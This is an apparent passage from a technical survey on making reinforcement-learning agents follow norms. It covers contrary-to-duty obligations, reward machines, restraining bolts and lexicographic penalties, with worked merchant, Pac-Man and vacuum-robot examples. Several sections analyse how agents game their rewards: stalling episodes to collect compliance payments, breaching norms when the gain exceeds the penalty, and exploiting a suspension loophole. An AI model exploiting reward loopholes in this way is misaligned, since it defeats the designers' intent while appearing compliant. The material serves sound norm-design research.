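In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a new rule at the third step of a run, and the planner adapted to it. A designer who had compiled the rules into a formula would have to generate a new formula, and would also have to retrain the agent unless it was the kind that can follow unfamiliar formulas.

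## Obligations that arise when another is violated

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after somebody violates another obligation, are difficult to express in a compliance specification. They make some breaches worse than others, but a specification only separates traces that comply from those that don't.

### Gentle murder

James William Forrester published the best-known example in 1984. Robinson, in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (1986, online 2010), gives its two rules: Smith must not murder Jones, and if Smith does murder Jones, he must do it gently. Suppose Smith murders Jones. Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of "ought", then produces a contradiction:

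1. Smith murders Jones, so he ought to murder him gently.
2. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones.
3. Whatever an obligatory act entails is obligatory too, so Smith ought to murder Jones.
4. But Smith ought not to murder Jones, and the logic doesn't allow both.

Forrester thought that logicians might have to give up the principle in step 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* traces the general problem to Roderick Chisholm in 1963, and philosophers still disagree about it. In *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Joaquin argues that Forrester's version is ill-formulated.

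LTL avoids the contradiction because it doesn't derive obligations. The formulas □¬murder and □(murder → gentle) are consistent, since a run without a murder satisfies both. But once Smith murders Jones, the first formula is false, so the conjunction is false however gently he does it. An agent whose reward depends only on the conjunction therefore has no reason to be gentle.

### Duties that make good a breach

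Some later acts make up for a breach, though gentleness doesn't make up for a murder. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* mentions commercial contracts, where a supplier who delivers defective goods may have to replace them. Governatori calls such duties *compensatory*. If somebody violates the primary duty but fulfils the compensatory one, the situation still counts as legal, though it is less ideal than if there had been no breach. Under Governatori's Privacy Act, for example, a company that illegally collects personal information can compensate by destroying it.

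Governatori also warns against the common shorthand of pairing "α is obligatory" with "if not α, then κ is obligatory". Under this shorthand, even a company that collects personal information with a court order would have to destroy it. The second duty must apply only when the first is violated, meaning that the first was in force and the company didn't fulfil it.

### Full and weak compliance

Let the primary duty be O(α|β), so that α is obligatory when β holds. The secondary duty is then O(κ|β ∧ ¬α), which requires κ whenever somebody violates the primary duty. In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues define two standards for a trace:

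- It is *fully compliant* if it complies with every obligation in the normative system.
- It is *weakly compliant* if, for every obligation that it violates, the system contains a matching secondary duty with which it complies.

| Trace | Fully compliant | Weakly compliant |
|---|---|---|
| No murder | yes | yes |
| Gentle murder | no | yes |
| Brutal murder | no | no |

Neufeld and colleagues prove that each standard makes one of the two duties redundant, assuming that no other obligation conflicts with either duty.

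Their first proposition is that removing the *secondary* duty doesn't change which traces are fully compliant. A trace that complies with every duty still complies with the rest after one is removed. Conversely, if a trace complies with every duty except perhaps the secondary one, it complies with the primary duty, so β ∧ ¬α never holds. The secondary duty therefore never comes into force, and the trace can't violate it. For example, a fully compliant Smith never murders anybody, so the rule about gentleness never applies to him.

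The second proposition is that removing the *primary* duty doesn't change which traces are weakly compliant. It also requires that no other norm depend on α being obligatory, and that no further duty apply when the secondary duty is violated. Removing the primary duty takes away one requirement, so a weakly compliant trace stays weakly compliant. Conversely, a trace that is weakly compliant without the primary duty must comply with the secondary duty, because no further duty excuses a violation. If the primary duty is restored, the trace may violate it, but is still weakly compliant because it complies with the matching secondary duty.

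This proof needs a third condition, which the paper doesn't list, that the primary duty is not also the secondary duty to another duty. Suppose a town bans dogs, requires a fence around any dog, and requires a leash for any dog without a fence. A household with a fenced dog is weakly compliant. If the town drops the fence rule, the household still violates the ban, but no remaining duty covers every violation of the ban, so the household is no longer weakly compliant.

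Neufeld and colleagues consider weak compliance suitable for legal compensation but not for murder, because it would permit killing as long as it was done gently.

### The pacifist merchant

They illustrate both standards with a "pacifist" merchant, who must stay out of dangerous squares but, if he is in one, must negotiate by unloading his goods. The map has two dangerous squares and he can avoid only the second, so he should cross the first, unload his goods there, and go around the second.

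For full compliance, the program that turns norms into formulas returned a ban on four kinds of state: being in danger with no goods, with wood, with ore and with both. The ban simplifies to

□¬at_danger

The merchant then can't leave home without breaking it. As the first proposition predicts, the duty to negotiate has disappeared from the formula.

For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban on dangerous squares and ran the program again. The result was equivalent to

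□(at_danger → ¬empty ∧ X empty)

so whenever the merchant is in danger, he must have goods now and none at the next step. The best path under this formula goes through *both* dangerous squares, because nothing in it discourages entering them. It also has an odd side effect. A merchant who enters a dangerous square with no goods breaks the formula whatever he does next. Writing □(at_danger ∧ ¬empty → X empty) would fix this.

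As in their other tests of the formulas, Neufeld and colleagues chose these paths by hand, so no agent learned either behaviour.

They compared these paths with that of a merchant under their *normative supervisor*, a separate system that uses the deontic logic to filter his actions during the run. This merchant took the intended path. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, explains that when no lawful action is available, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and recommends the one that violates least. The supervisor can therefore distinguish between two unlawful actions, which is not possible with □¬at_danger.

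### More than two verdicts

Standard deontic logic has a similar problem, according to *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*. It calls an act obligatory if the act happens in every perfect world. If dogs are forbidden, no perfect world contains a dog, so the logic has no place for a duty to fence one in. The paper instead ranks situations by comparing pairs that differ in only one respect. Its imaginary town bans dogs, requires a fence where there is a dog, and bans fences where there is none. These three rules give four levels, from best to worst:

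1. no dog and no fence
2. a fence but no dog
3. a dog behind a fence
4. a dog without a fence

A single true-or-false formula has to put at least two of these levels together.

Automata can easily track such cases. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) presents a method for checking business processes as they run, where some rules apply only after another is violated. Its successor, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), uses four verdicts, which distinguish a permanent violation from one that the rest of the trace could still repair. A permanent violation of one rule can then activate a compensating rule.

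Rewards don't help with these obligations if they depend only on whether an action complies with the norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives every unlawful action the same penalty. Suppose an agent ought to attend a meeting, and ought to send apologies if it doesn't. It can attend, send apologies, or do neither, but it can take only one action at a time. The duty to attend therefore implies a ban on both alternatives, and sending apologies receives the same penalty as doing nothing. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the normative system an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn from them without further help from the supervisor.

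### A machine with two penalties

The following reward machine is an illustration not taken from any of these papers. It keeps a record of a breach for one step and has separate penalties for committing the breach and for ignoring the secondary duty. Its rewards add to those the agent already receives for its task.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
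| clear | breach | violated | −a |
| clear | anything else | clear | 0 |
| violated | secondary duty fulfilled | clear | 0 |
| violated | anything else | clear | −b |

Suppose the agent has one chance to commit a breach, and there is no discounting. The breach earns it g points from its task, and fulfilling the secondary duty loses it c points. The last two columns use a = 40, b = 200 and c = 100.

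| Conduct | Change in return | If g = 120 | If g = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breach, then fulfil the secondary duty | g − a − c | −20 | 20 |
| Breach, then ignore the secondary duty | g − a − b | −120 | −80 |

After a breach, the agent fulfils the secondary duty if c < b. Whichever option it prefers, the breach costs it a plus the smaller of b and c. It therefore commits the breach only if

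g > a + min(b, c)

With these numbers the threshold is 140. If the designer lowers b to 30, the threshold falls to 70, and an agent that stands to gain 120 commits the breach and ignores the secondary duty. A small penalty for ignoring the secondary duty therefore weakens the primary duty too. Raising b above 100 does not deter the breach further, because the agent already prefers to fulfil the secondary duty.

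The same machine can produce the pacifist merchant's intended path. The merchant leaves home if the trip to the market is worth more than 140 points, before he counts the goods he gives up on the way. He can't avoid the penalty a on that trip, but he can avoid b by unloading. He enters the second dangerous square only if the extra resources on that route are worth more than another 140. If the trip is worth 400 and the extra resources are worth 100, he crosses the first square, unloads there and avoids the second.

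Each of the formulas in Neufeld and colleagues' example corresponds to setting one penalty to zero. With b = 0, the merchant loses 40 points for entering danger but has no reason to unload, much as under the full-compliance formula. With a = 0, he can enter danger without a penalty as long as he unloads, as under the weak formula. When both are positive, the machine's rewards for the three kinds of conduct are 0, −a and −(a + b), which puts them in the right order.

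Temporal logic can also express these penalties. In a run with at most one breach, the designer can subtract *a* once if ◇breach holds and *b* once if ◇(breach ∧ X ¬repair) holds, where *repair* means that the agent fulfils the secondary duty. Each formula is only true or false, but together they distinguish compliance, a repaired breach and an unrepaired breach. The pacifist merchant's difficulty therefore comes from using a single verdict for the whole normative system, and graded rewards avoid it. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues attached separate penalties to violations in this way, and a merchant trained with them learned the pacifist norms.

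The "violated" state is needed only because the secondary duty is due one step after the breach. The gentle murder case doesn't need it, since a single label shows both whether Smith murders Jones and whether he does so gently. If a new breach can happen while the machine is in "violated", the table needs another row, because otherwise the agent wouldn't incur the penalty a for that breach.

### Adding a refund

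For a compensatory duty, the designer can refund f points when the agent fulfils it. The change in return for a breach followed by compensation is then g − a + f − c, and the agent commits the breach if

g > a + min(b, c − f)

A full refund (f = a = 40) lowers the threshold from 140 to 100. An agent that gains 120 from the breach now commits it and then compensates, ending up 20 points better off. A partial refund fits Governatori's description better, because a compensated breach is then still slightly worse than no breach. If f exceeds a + c, the agent profits from committing breaches just to compensate for them, even when g is 0.

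Without discounting, a machine with a refund of f gives the same total rewards as one with no refund and penalties of a − f for the breach and b + f for ignoring the secondary duty. A full refund is therefore equivalent to setting the breach penalty to zero, which matches weak compliance. The agent's returns also don't show whether the designer intended compensation or simply set a low penalty for the breach.

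Discounting makes a delayed secondary duty count for less. If the duty falls due ten steps after the breach and γ is 0.9, b and c are each worth about 65% less when discounted back to the breach. In the example without a refund, this lowers the threshold from 140 to about 75. A 40-point refund ten steps after the breach would offset only about 14 points of the original penalty.

### Learning and testing what happens after a breach

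An agent that rarely breaks the primary duty gets little practice at the secondary duty. As with the borrowed axe, it can learn the penalty b from counterfactual experience without breaching the primary duty, but it still has to try the required act in suitable places.

Testing has the same difficulty, since an agent that behaves well may never show what it would do after a breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) therefore forces the breach. One test made the agent move north against its primary duty, then checked whether, from the resulting state, it had an obligation to reach a checkpoint at the next step with a probability of at least 0.7. It did, because the test placed a high reward on the checkpoint. The same method works for other duties if the tester starts from each state that would follow a violation.

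Waldner and colleagues also gave their robot arm, which follows a planner rather than a learned reward, a secondary duty to move the cube out of the forbidden centre cell if it is there. The program then makes the nearest legal cell the robot's new goal. When the experimenters changed the rules partway through 400 runs, the cube was in the centre in 152 of them. In 112 of those, the centre had been permitted until the change. By the next step, the robot had moved the cube to a legal cell in 114 of the 152 runs.

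In their main experiment, however, the program imposed this duty on the law-abiding robot 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre; the robot had misjudged its position. A reward machine that relied on equally poor labels would deduct *a* from the reward of an agent that had done nothing wrong, then deduct *b* unless the agent made a needless repair.

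## Rewarding compliance or punishing violation

Once each norm has its own reward, the designer can either give the agent points while it complies or take points away when it doesn't. The two schemes can be equivalent when episodes have a fixed length. But an agent that earns points for complying also earns them while the norm doesn't apply, so if it can influence how long an episode lasts, it may gain by prolonging it.

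### The restraining bolt

In *Star Wars*, droid owners fit restraining bolts to limit what their droids do. De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed the name for a set of rules that one party attaches to an agent built by another. Their restraining bolt is a pair

⟨𝓛, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩

where each φᵢ is an LTLf formula and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. 𝓛 is the set of possible labels, which come from the bolt's own sensors. The agent can't see these labels. It has its own states S and its own reward function R.

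As before, each formula becomes a DFA, here with the accepting states Fᵢ. At every step, the bolt reads the label, moves the automata, and gives the agent their new states q′₁, …, q′ₘ along with any reward due. The agent learns on an *extended MDP*, a product MDP with the states ⟨q₁, …, qₘ, s⟩ and the reward

R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which q′ᵢ is in Fᵢ

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from these states alone, without the labels. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that ⟨q₁, …, qₘ, s⟩ and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next label. Suppose the bolt has a clock and the merchant can't see the sun. Whether the sun sets at the next step depends on the hour, which the merchant's square and the automaton's state may not reveal. The Vienna group's version avoids this problem because its labels depend only on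 the agent's own state and action.

One of their experiments simulates a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows its own position and where the people and the refreshments are, but it can't identify anybody or remember who has received what. Without the bolt, it learns to bring one item to whoever is nearest. The bolt can detect who each guest is, how old they are and what they have received, and its formula requires the robot to serve everybody exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. With two guests, and so four deliveries, the robot took about a minute of training to learn a policy that satisfied the formula. It could respect the ban on alcohol without seeing anybody's age, presumably because the guests sat in fixed places.

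In another experiment, De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to two agents playing the video game Breakout. One could only move its paddle, while the other could also shoot at the bricks. Both learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, as the bolt required.

These results show that the method can work, but they don't measure how reliably it does. De Giacomo and colleagues chose a training time for each problem that was long enough for the agent to always find a policy consistent with the formula. They also don't guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy its bolt, since a designer can write a formula that no behaviour satisfies.

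### Payment while the norm doesn't apply

The compliance specification of a conditional norm has the form □(β → φ), where β is the trigger. Neufeld and colleagues point out that if β is false throughout a trace, the automaton for this formula is in an accepting state at every step. A bolt that rewards satisfying the formula therefore rewards the agent at every step until it breaks the norm, even when the norm requires nothing. In their experiments, agents with such bolts extended their runs to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles.

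A small map illustrates the problem. The merchant starts on a dangerous square and can fight his way out. He can then extract ore from a rock and wood from a tree before he reaches the market. He earns the usual 50 points per extraction and 100 per sale. The bolt gives him r points per step for satisfying □(at_tree → ¬extract), the ban on taking wood. If he keeps trying to run away instead of fighting, he stays on the dangerous square, and after 15 failed attempts the episode ends with a penalty of 50 points.

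The table gives the discounted return of several policies for γ = 0.9. Neufeld and colleagues compare the first three. The fourth policy and the last column are relevant later.

| Policy | Merchant's own rewards | From the bolt, if a breach costs one payment | From the bolt, if payments stop after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ore and go to the market | 75.4 | 6.51r | 6.51r |
| Take the ore and the wood | 143.0 | 5.86r | 3.44r |
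| Stay on the dangerous square to the end | −10.3 | 7.94r | 7.94r |
| Wait there for 14 turns, then take the ore to the market | 17.2 | 9.20r | 9.20r |

The designer wants the first policy. For it to beat the second, r must outweigh the value of the wood:

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14

For it to beat the third, r must be small enough that staying put isn't worthwhile:

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 59.99

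No value of r meets both conditions, because a reward large enough to protect the tree also keeps the merchant among the bandits. Neufeld and colleagues concede that a different discount factor γ might help, but note that the designer may already have tuned γ for the agent's own task.

### When the payments stop for good

The lower bound rests on the doubtful assumption that the merchant loses only one reward from the restraining bolt, rγ⁴, for the step at which it extracts the wood, and starts receiving the rewards again at the next step. But a trace that has broken an "always" formula can never satisfy it again. The automaton enters a non-accepting trap state, so under the definition of the restraining bolt the merchant also loses every later reward from the bolt.

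With the continued loss, he gives up payments at steps 4 to 9 instead of only at step 4, and the condition becomes

r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) ≈ 22.0

The two bounds no longer conflict. With r = 40, for example, the first policy has a return of 335.9, the third 307.3 and the second 280.6. The published example therefore doesn't prove that no suitable reward exists.

The fourth policy brings the difficulty back, however. The merchant can let the bandits attack for 14 turns, collect r for each, and then fight his way out and finish the job. Waiting for k turns multiplies the value of his own rewards by γᵏ, but adds k payments. It pays if

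r > (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰)(1 − γ) / γ¹⁰ ≈ 21.6

This threshold is the same for any k. Since r must exceed 22.0 to protect the tree, any reward large enough to protect it also makes waiting worthwhile. With r = 40, waiting for 14 turns raises the return from 335.9 to 385.3. The merchant still obeys the norm and does his job, but he first waits as long as he can.

The gap between 21.6 and 22.0 is narrow enough that slightly less valuable wood would open a range of suitable rewards. A lower discount factor also helps. With γ = 0.8 and the continued loss, any r between about 20.7 and 79.6 makes prompt compliance the best of the four policies. The risk of lingering therefore depends on the map and the discount factor, and it grows as γ approaches 1, because the agent then loses less by postponing its task.

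The trap state also means that, as with the handwritten reward machine, only the merchant's first piece of wood costs him anything.

### One payment at the end

De Giacomo and colleagues' bolt can also pay only once. They suggest a special proposition, *Done*, that becomes true when the episode ends. If the formula is

◇Done ∧ □(at_tree → ¬extract)

the merchant receives r at the end of the episode, provided that he has never taken wood. Waiting then only delays the payment. If the payment arrives together with the proceeds of the sale, any r above about 194 makes prompt compliance the best of the four policies when γ = 0.9.

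This removes the reason to linger, but a single reward has to motivate compliance for the whole episode. Discounting shrinks that reward in a long episode, and the first breach forfeits it, so later breaches again carry no penalty.

De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments could hardly have revealed the lingering problem, because each episode ended as soon as the automaton reached a state that satisfied the formula, or one from which the agent could no longer satisfy it. That rule suits a goal such as serving all the guests. But with a ban, the automaton starts in an accepting state, so the episode would end after one step.

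### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues instead reward the negation of the compliance specification, with a minus sign. Their *normative restraining bolt* is

⟨L, {(ψ₁, −r₁), …, (ψₙ, −rₙ)}⟩

where L is the labelling function, each ψᵢ is a violation specification, obtained as shown earlier, and each rᵢ is positive. In state s, with the automata in states q₁, …, qₙ, action a earns

R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s) ∪ {a}) is in Fᵢ

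The automata read both the current state's label and the action, so a specification can forbid the act of taking wood itself. If the norm isn't in force, the automaton doesn't reach an accepting state, and the agent gets only its own reward.

On the small map, a penalty of p points for taking the wood changes only the second policy, whose return becomes 143.0 − 0.656p. The merchant obeys promptly if p is above 103.14, the same threshold as before, because losing one payment is equivalent to a fine of that size. There is no upper bound on p, because staying put is worth −10.3 and waiting 17.2 whatever the penalty.

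The two kinds of bolt are closely related. A payment of r at each step without a breach equals a payment of r at every step minus a fine of r at each step with one. Over T steps, the unconditional part adds up to

r(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

which depends only on how long the run lasts. If every run has the same length, or never ends, this sum is the same for all policies, and both bolts rank them identically, provided that a breach costs one payment. The incentive to linger comes entirely from this sum, so it affects only agents that can influence T.

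Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced obligation to necessity and sanctions. On his account, α is obligatory if a failure to bring about α necessarily leads to a sanction. With N for "necessarily" and V for the sanction, this is

O(α) = N(¬α → V)

The normative bolt replaces the sanction V, which is either true or false, with a numerical penalty. Penalties can differ between norms and add up when an agent breaks several. However, V marks an act as wrong, while a number alone doesn't show whether the agent is being fined for a wrong act or charged a fee for a permitted one.

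An agent can also breach a norm because the reward outweighs the penalty. For this reason, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against subtracting penalties from the task reward. If the task reward has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is certain to outweigh it. In the merchant's game, though, the number of trees and rocks limits the possible gains, so a large enough penalty would outweigh them. The paper also rejects multiplying the reward by 0 after a violation, because this would raise a negative reward to 0 and count two violations the same as one. For example, the merchant loses points for unloading away from the market, and a breach at the same step would cancel that loss.

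### Resetting after a breach

The automaton for a violation specification has the opposite problem to the automaton for a ban. Its trap state is accepting, so after one breach the agent would lose points at every later step, whatever it did. The resetting rule described earlier prevents this, and Neufeld and colleagues built it into the extended MDP in 2025. Under a maintenance duty, the automaton returns only to the state before the breach, because returning to the initial state would cancel the rest of the duty, and somebody who left quarantine once could then stay out permanently.

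In the pacifist case study below, the merchant loses 5 points for entering danger. Without resetting, he would lose 5 points at every step from the first dangerous square to the end of the episode. Entering the second dangerous square would add no further penalty, and Neufeld and colleagues note that in that case he would have gone through it. The repeated penalty would also give him a reason to end the episode quickly rather than linger.

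### Exceptions as refunds

The normative bolt represents a strong permission as a second formula whose reward cancels the penalty. Suppose α is forbidden when β₁ holds, but permitted when β₂ holds as well. The bolt then contains the two pairs

(◇(α ∧ β₁), −r) and (◇(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂), +r)

If the agent does α when only β₁ holds, it loses r points. If β₂ holds too, it loses r points and regains them at the same step. Writing the exception into the ban would give the same rewards, but keeping the formulas separate lets the designer withdraw the exception later by deleting its pair.

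The refund has to match the penalty exactly, which becomes harder with several exceptions. Suppose one exception allows the merchant to take wood while he has none, and another allows everybody to take wood in winter. On a winter day, a merchant without wood who fells a tree would lose 100 points and receive 200, so the bolt would reward him for something that is merely allowed. The designer has to add a third formula for the overlap, with a reward of −100, or combine both exceptions in a single formula.

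A normative bolt also allows for only those exceptions that somebody has written down. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) proposes a version that treats norms as arising from human values and allows violations that those values justify.

### Three case studies

Neufeld and colleagues used Q-tables to test normative bolts in the Travelling Merchant game. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight the bandits. For each of three normative systems, they set the penalties by hand and trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes.

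| System | Norm | Formula in the bolt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | F(at_danger) | ◇at_danger | −5 |
| Pacifist | O(unload \| at_danger ∧ attack) | ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | −120 |
| Environmentally friendly | F(extract \| at_tree) | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) | −100 |
| Environmentally friendly | P(extract \| at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood) | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 |
| Early | Reach the market before sundown after being at home | ◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)) | −50 |

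The pacifist merchant couldn't avoid the first dangerous square, so he crossed it and gave up his goods to the bandits, which fulfilled the contrary-to-duty obligation. He then fulfilled the primary obligation by going around the second, although the route through it offered more resources. The earlier formulas, which gave a single verdict for the whole system, had failed to produce this path. A penalty of only 5 points was enough to keep him off the second square, probably because entering it would again have meant giving up his goods or losing 120 points.

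The environmentally friendly merchant took wood once, when the exception allowed it, and left the other trees alone. The early merchant chose a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time. In all three cases, the merchant still traded within the norms.

The pacifist result depended partly on the game's setup. Neufeld and colleagues configured the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, which forced him through the first dangerous square. Their 2025 paper reports that without this constraint, and with the ban on dangerous squares as his only norm, the merchant circles near his home until the episode times out.

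This looks like lingering, but the merchant earns nothing by circling. He stays because the penalty for crossing the square outweighs the discounted value of the trip. Staying is also arguably what the norm demands, since a merchant at home complies with a ban on entering danger. If the designer wants him to trade anyway, they have to add a second norm that requires it and decide which norm takes priority.

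### Beyond the merchant's game

These case studies use tabular learning on a single small map, and Neufeld and colleagues show one resulting path for each system. They don't report how many norms the merchant broke during training, when he had to incur the penalties to learn about them. They also set the penalties by trial and error, which their later papers avoid.

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues tested the bolts in a larger and less predictable game, a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts that wander at random. The player earns 200 points for eating a ghost while it is temporarily vulnerable, but one norm forbids eating ghosts. They trained neural networks instead of using a table, with two standard methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimization. They averaged each result over 20 trained policies and 10,000 games per policy.

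The norm cut the number of ghosts the players ate per game from about 3.7 to 0.009 under the first method and 0.005 under the second. They won slightly more often, but their average score fell from about 1,500 to between 840 and 870 because they no longer collected points for ghosts.

The researchers then added an exception that allows the player to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The deep Q-networks learned the distinction well, eating 1.9 blue ghosts per game and only 0.05 orange ones. The players trained with the other method broke the ban less often, but ate only 0.7 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.8 without any norms. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that these players had trouble telling the ghosts apart. They would rank above the deep Q-networks if judged only by violations, although they mostly passed up the blue ghosts they were allowed to eat.

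## Conflicting norms and the size of the penalties

If the penalty is fixed, the merchant fells a tree whenever the wood is worth more to him than the penalty, but a prohibition should still hold when timber becomes more valuable. Neufeld and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that an agent with an arbitrarily chosen penalty probably won't put the norm ahead of its main goal.

One option is to compute a penalty that exceeds anything the agent could gain by breaking the norm in its particular environment. Another is to rank the norm strictly above the task, so that task performance matters only when choosing between policies that follow the norm equally well. Researchers call this ranking *lexicographic* because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Norms can also conflict with one another, and the agent then needs some basis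 for choosing which one to break.

### Paying to suspend a norm

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) treat two duties as conflicting when both are in force but the agent can't fulfil both. If a single formula joined such norms and couldn't be satisfied, every policy would tie for best, so the paper keeps the norms separate. Each norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩ of a positive weight w and an LTL formula φ.

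At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the label as usual and the agent pays nothing. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips the label and stays in its current state, and the agent incurs the cost w. The total cost of a run is

Σ γᵗ · (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

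A merchant who has to cross a dangerous square can suspend □¬at_danger for that one step. He incurs the penalty w once, and the ban applies again at the next step because the automaton never enters its trap state.

The planner works on a product MDP with states ⟨s, q₁, …, qₙ⟩. Each of its actions combines an ordinary action with n choices between keeping and suspending. Planning has three stages:

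1. Find the regions of the product where the agent can stay forever while every automaton accepts.
2. Compute the cheapest way to stay in each region.
3. Compute the cheapest way to reach a region from everywhere else.

After each step of the run, the agent reconsiders its earlier choices. If an unlucky transition has broken a norm, the agent can retroactively suspend the norm for that step. This incurs a penalty of w but keeps the automaton out of its trap state.

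This restricts the agent to the actions with the lowest penalties for violating norms, and another algorithm may pursue rewards using only those actions. No reward can therefore outweigh a norm, but the weights still determine how violations of one norm trade off against violations of another.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with γ = 0.99 and a human who wanders between them. They chose the weights by hand, giving 1 to keeping all rooms clean, 5 to not talking to a person who is speaking, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 to not injuring people or letting them come to harm.

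In the scenario with only the cleaning norm, the robot occasionally suspended the norm to recharge. Perfect obedience was impossible because the human kept making messes and the battery ran down. The other three scenarios involved conflicts between norms.

| Scenario | Cost of the options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot dries up in three steps | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 ≈ 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait |
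| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn the human, who has a 0.125 chance of walking in | Ignore it for one step: at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuum |
| Broken glass, and the robot can warn the human, who has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone | Warn, then leave the glass: 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Warn |

The last choice depends on the discount factor. Leaving the glass means suspending the cleaning norm forever, which carries a penalty of 100 points at γ = 0.99 but 200 at γ = 0.995. At the higher value, the total penalty for warning would be about 204 points, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable to discount the wrongness of future violations. They also see problems with the alternatives, since a fixed horizon is just as short-sighted and an average penalty per step gives temporary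 violations no weight.

The suspension rule also has a loophole for duties that last. A person who tests positive can suspend the quarantine norm on the day of the test, so the automaton never registers the result. They then incur the penalty w only once and can stay outside indefinitely, whereas suspending the norm on each day outside would incur w every time.

The method requires knowing all the transition probabilities, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, each ordinary action has 1,024 versions, one for each combination of norms kept and suspended.

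### The smallest sufficient penalty

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, compute how much weight moral values need instead of choosing it by hand. Their work builds on an earlier method, *ethical embedding*, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes as combining separate rewards for the agent's own objective and for ethical behaviour into one. The method gives the ethical reward the smallest weight that guarantees every optimal policy achieves the highest possible ethical value, to interfere with learning as little as possible.

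A finite weight is enough when the environment is finite. Let T(π) be the expected task return of a policy π from the start, and D(π) its expected discounted number of violations. Let π* be the policy with the best task return among those with the fewest violations. The penalty w for each violation then has to satisfy

w > [T(π) − T(π*)] / [D(π) − D(π*)]

for every policy π with more violations than π*. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any w above it will do. The penalty is still a price, but no gain in that environment is large enough to cover it.

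Because the probability of a breach is in the denominator, deterring an unlikely breach takes a large penalty. If a shortcut earns 10 extra points and carries a 0.001 chance of one breach, w has to exceed 10,000. With that penalty, the merchant would also give up a trip worth 400 points to avoid a 5% risk of a breach. Ranking the norm strictly above the task means accepting such trade-offs, but few people, for example, drive as though no trip could justify the slightest risk of breaking a traffic rule.

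The 2026 paper handles several ranked values. In its example, an autonomous vehicle balances safety, comfort and "achievement" (the vehicle's own objective), and its behaviour depends on their ranking.

### From a ranking to penalties

Neufeld and colleagues adapted this approach to restraining bolts. Their *ordered normative restraining bolt* is

⟨L, {φ₁, …, φ_N}, >⟩

where L is the labelling function, each φᵢ is a violation specification and > ranks them. The designer supplies no penalties. Each norm becomes a separate objective with a reward of −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, alongside the agent's own reward R.

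The aim is a *prioritized compliance policy*, which minimizes the expected discounted count of violations of the top norm. Among the policies that achieve this minimum, it also minimizes the count for the next norm, and so on down the ranking.

In an invented example of how the penalties work, a merchant must reach the market before sundown and stay out of dangerous squares, but the deadline ranks higher. He has three policies, and there is no discounting.

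| Policy | Deadline violations | Entries into danger | Points from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Rich route | 0 | 2 | 100 |

The ranking first eliminates staying at home, then the rich route, so the merchant should take the short route. The program has to find penalties r₁ for the deadline and r₂ for danger that make this the best policy.

It begins with *convex hull value iteration*, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best return from there. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes the extended version, which stores a set of vectors for each state, each with one entry per objective. For each action, an update takes one vector from each possible next state, scales it by that state's probability and the discount factor, and adds the scaled vectors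 to the immediate rewards. It repeats this for every combination of vectors, pools the results for all actions, and discards any vector that no weighting of the objectives would make best. The policies that produce the remaining vectors form the *convex hull*.

The program then picks out the vector of the desired policy π* and solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which every condition is linear. With the weights w⃗ = (r₁, …, r_N, 1), it has to

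minimise r₁ + … + r_N

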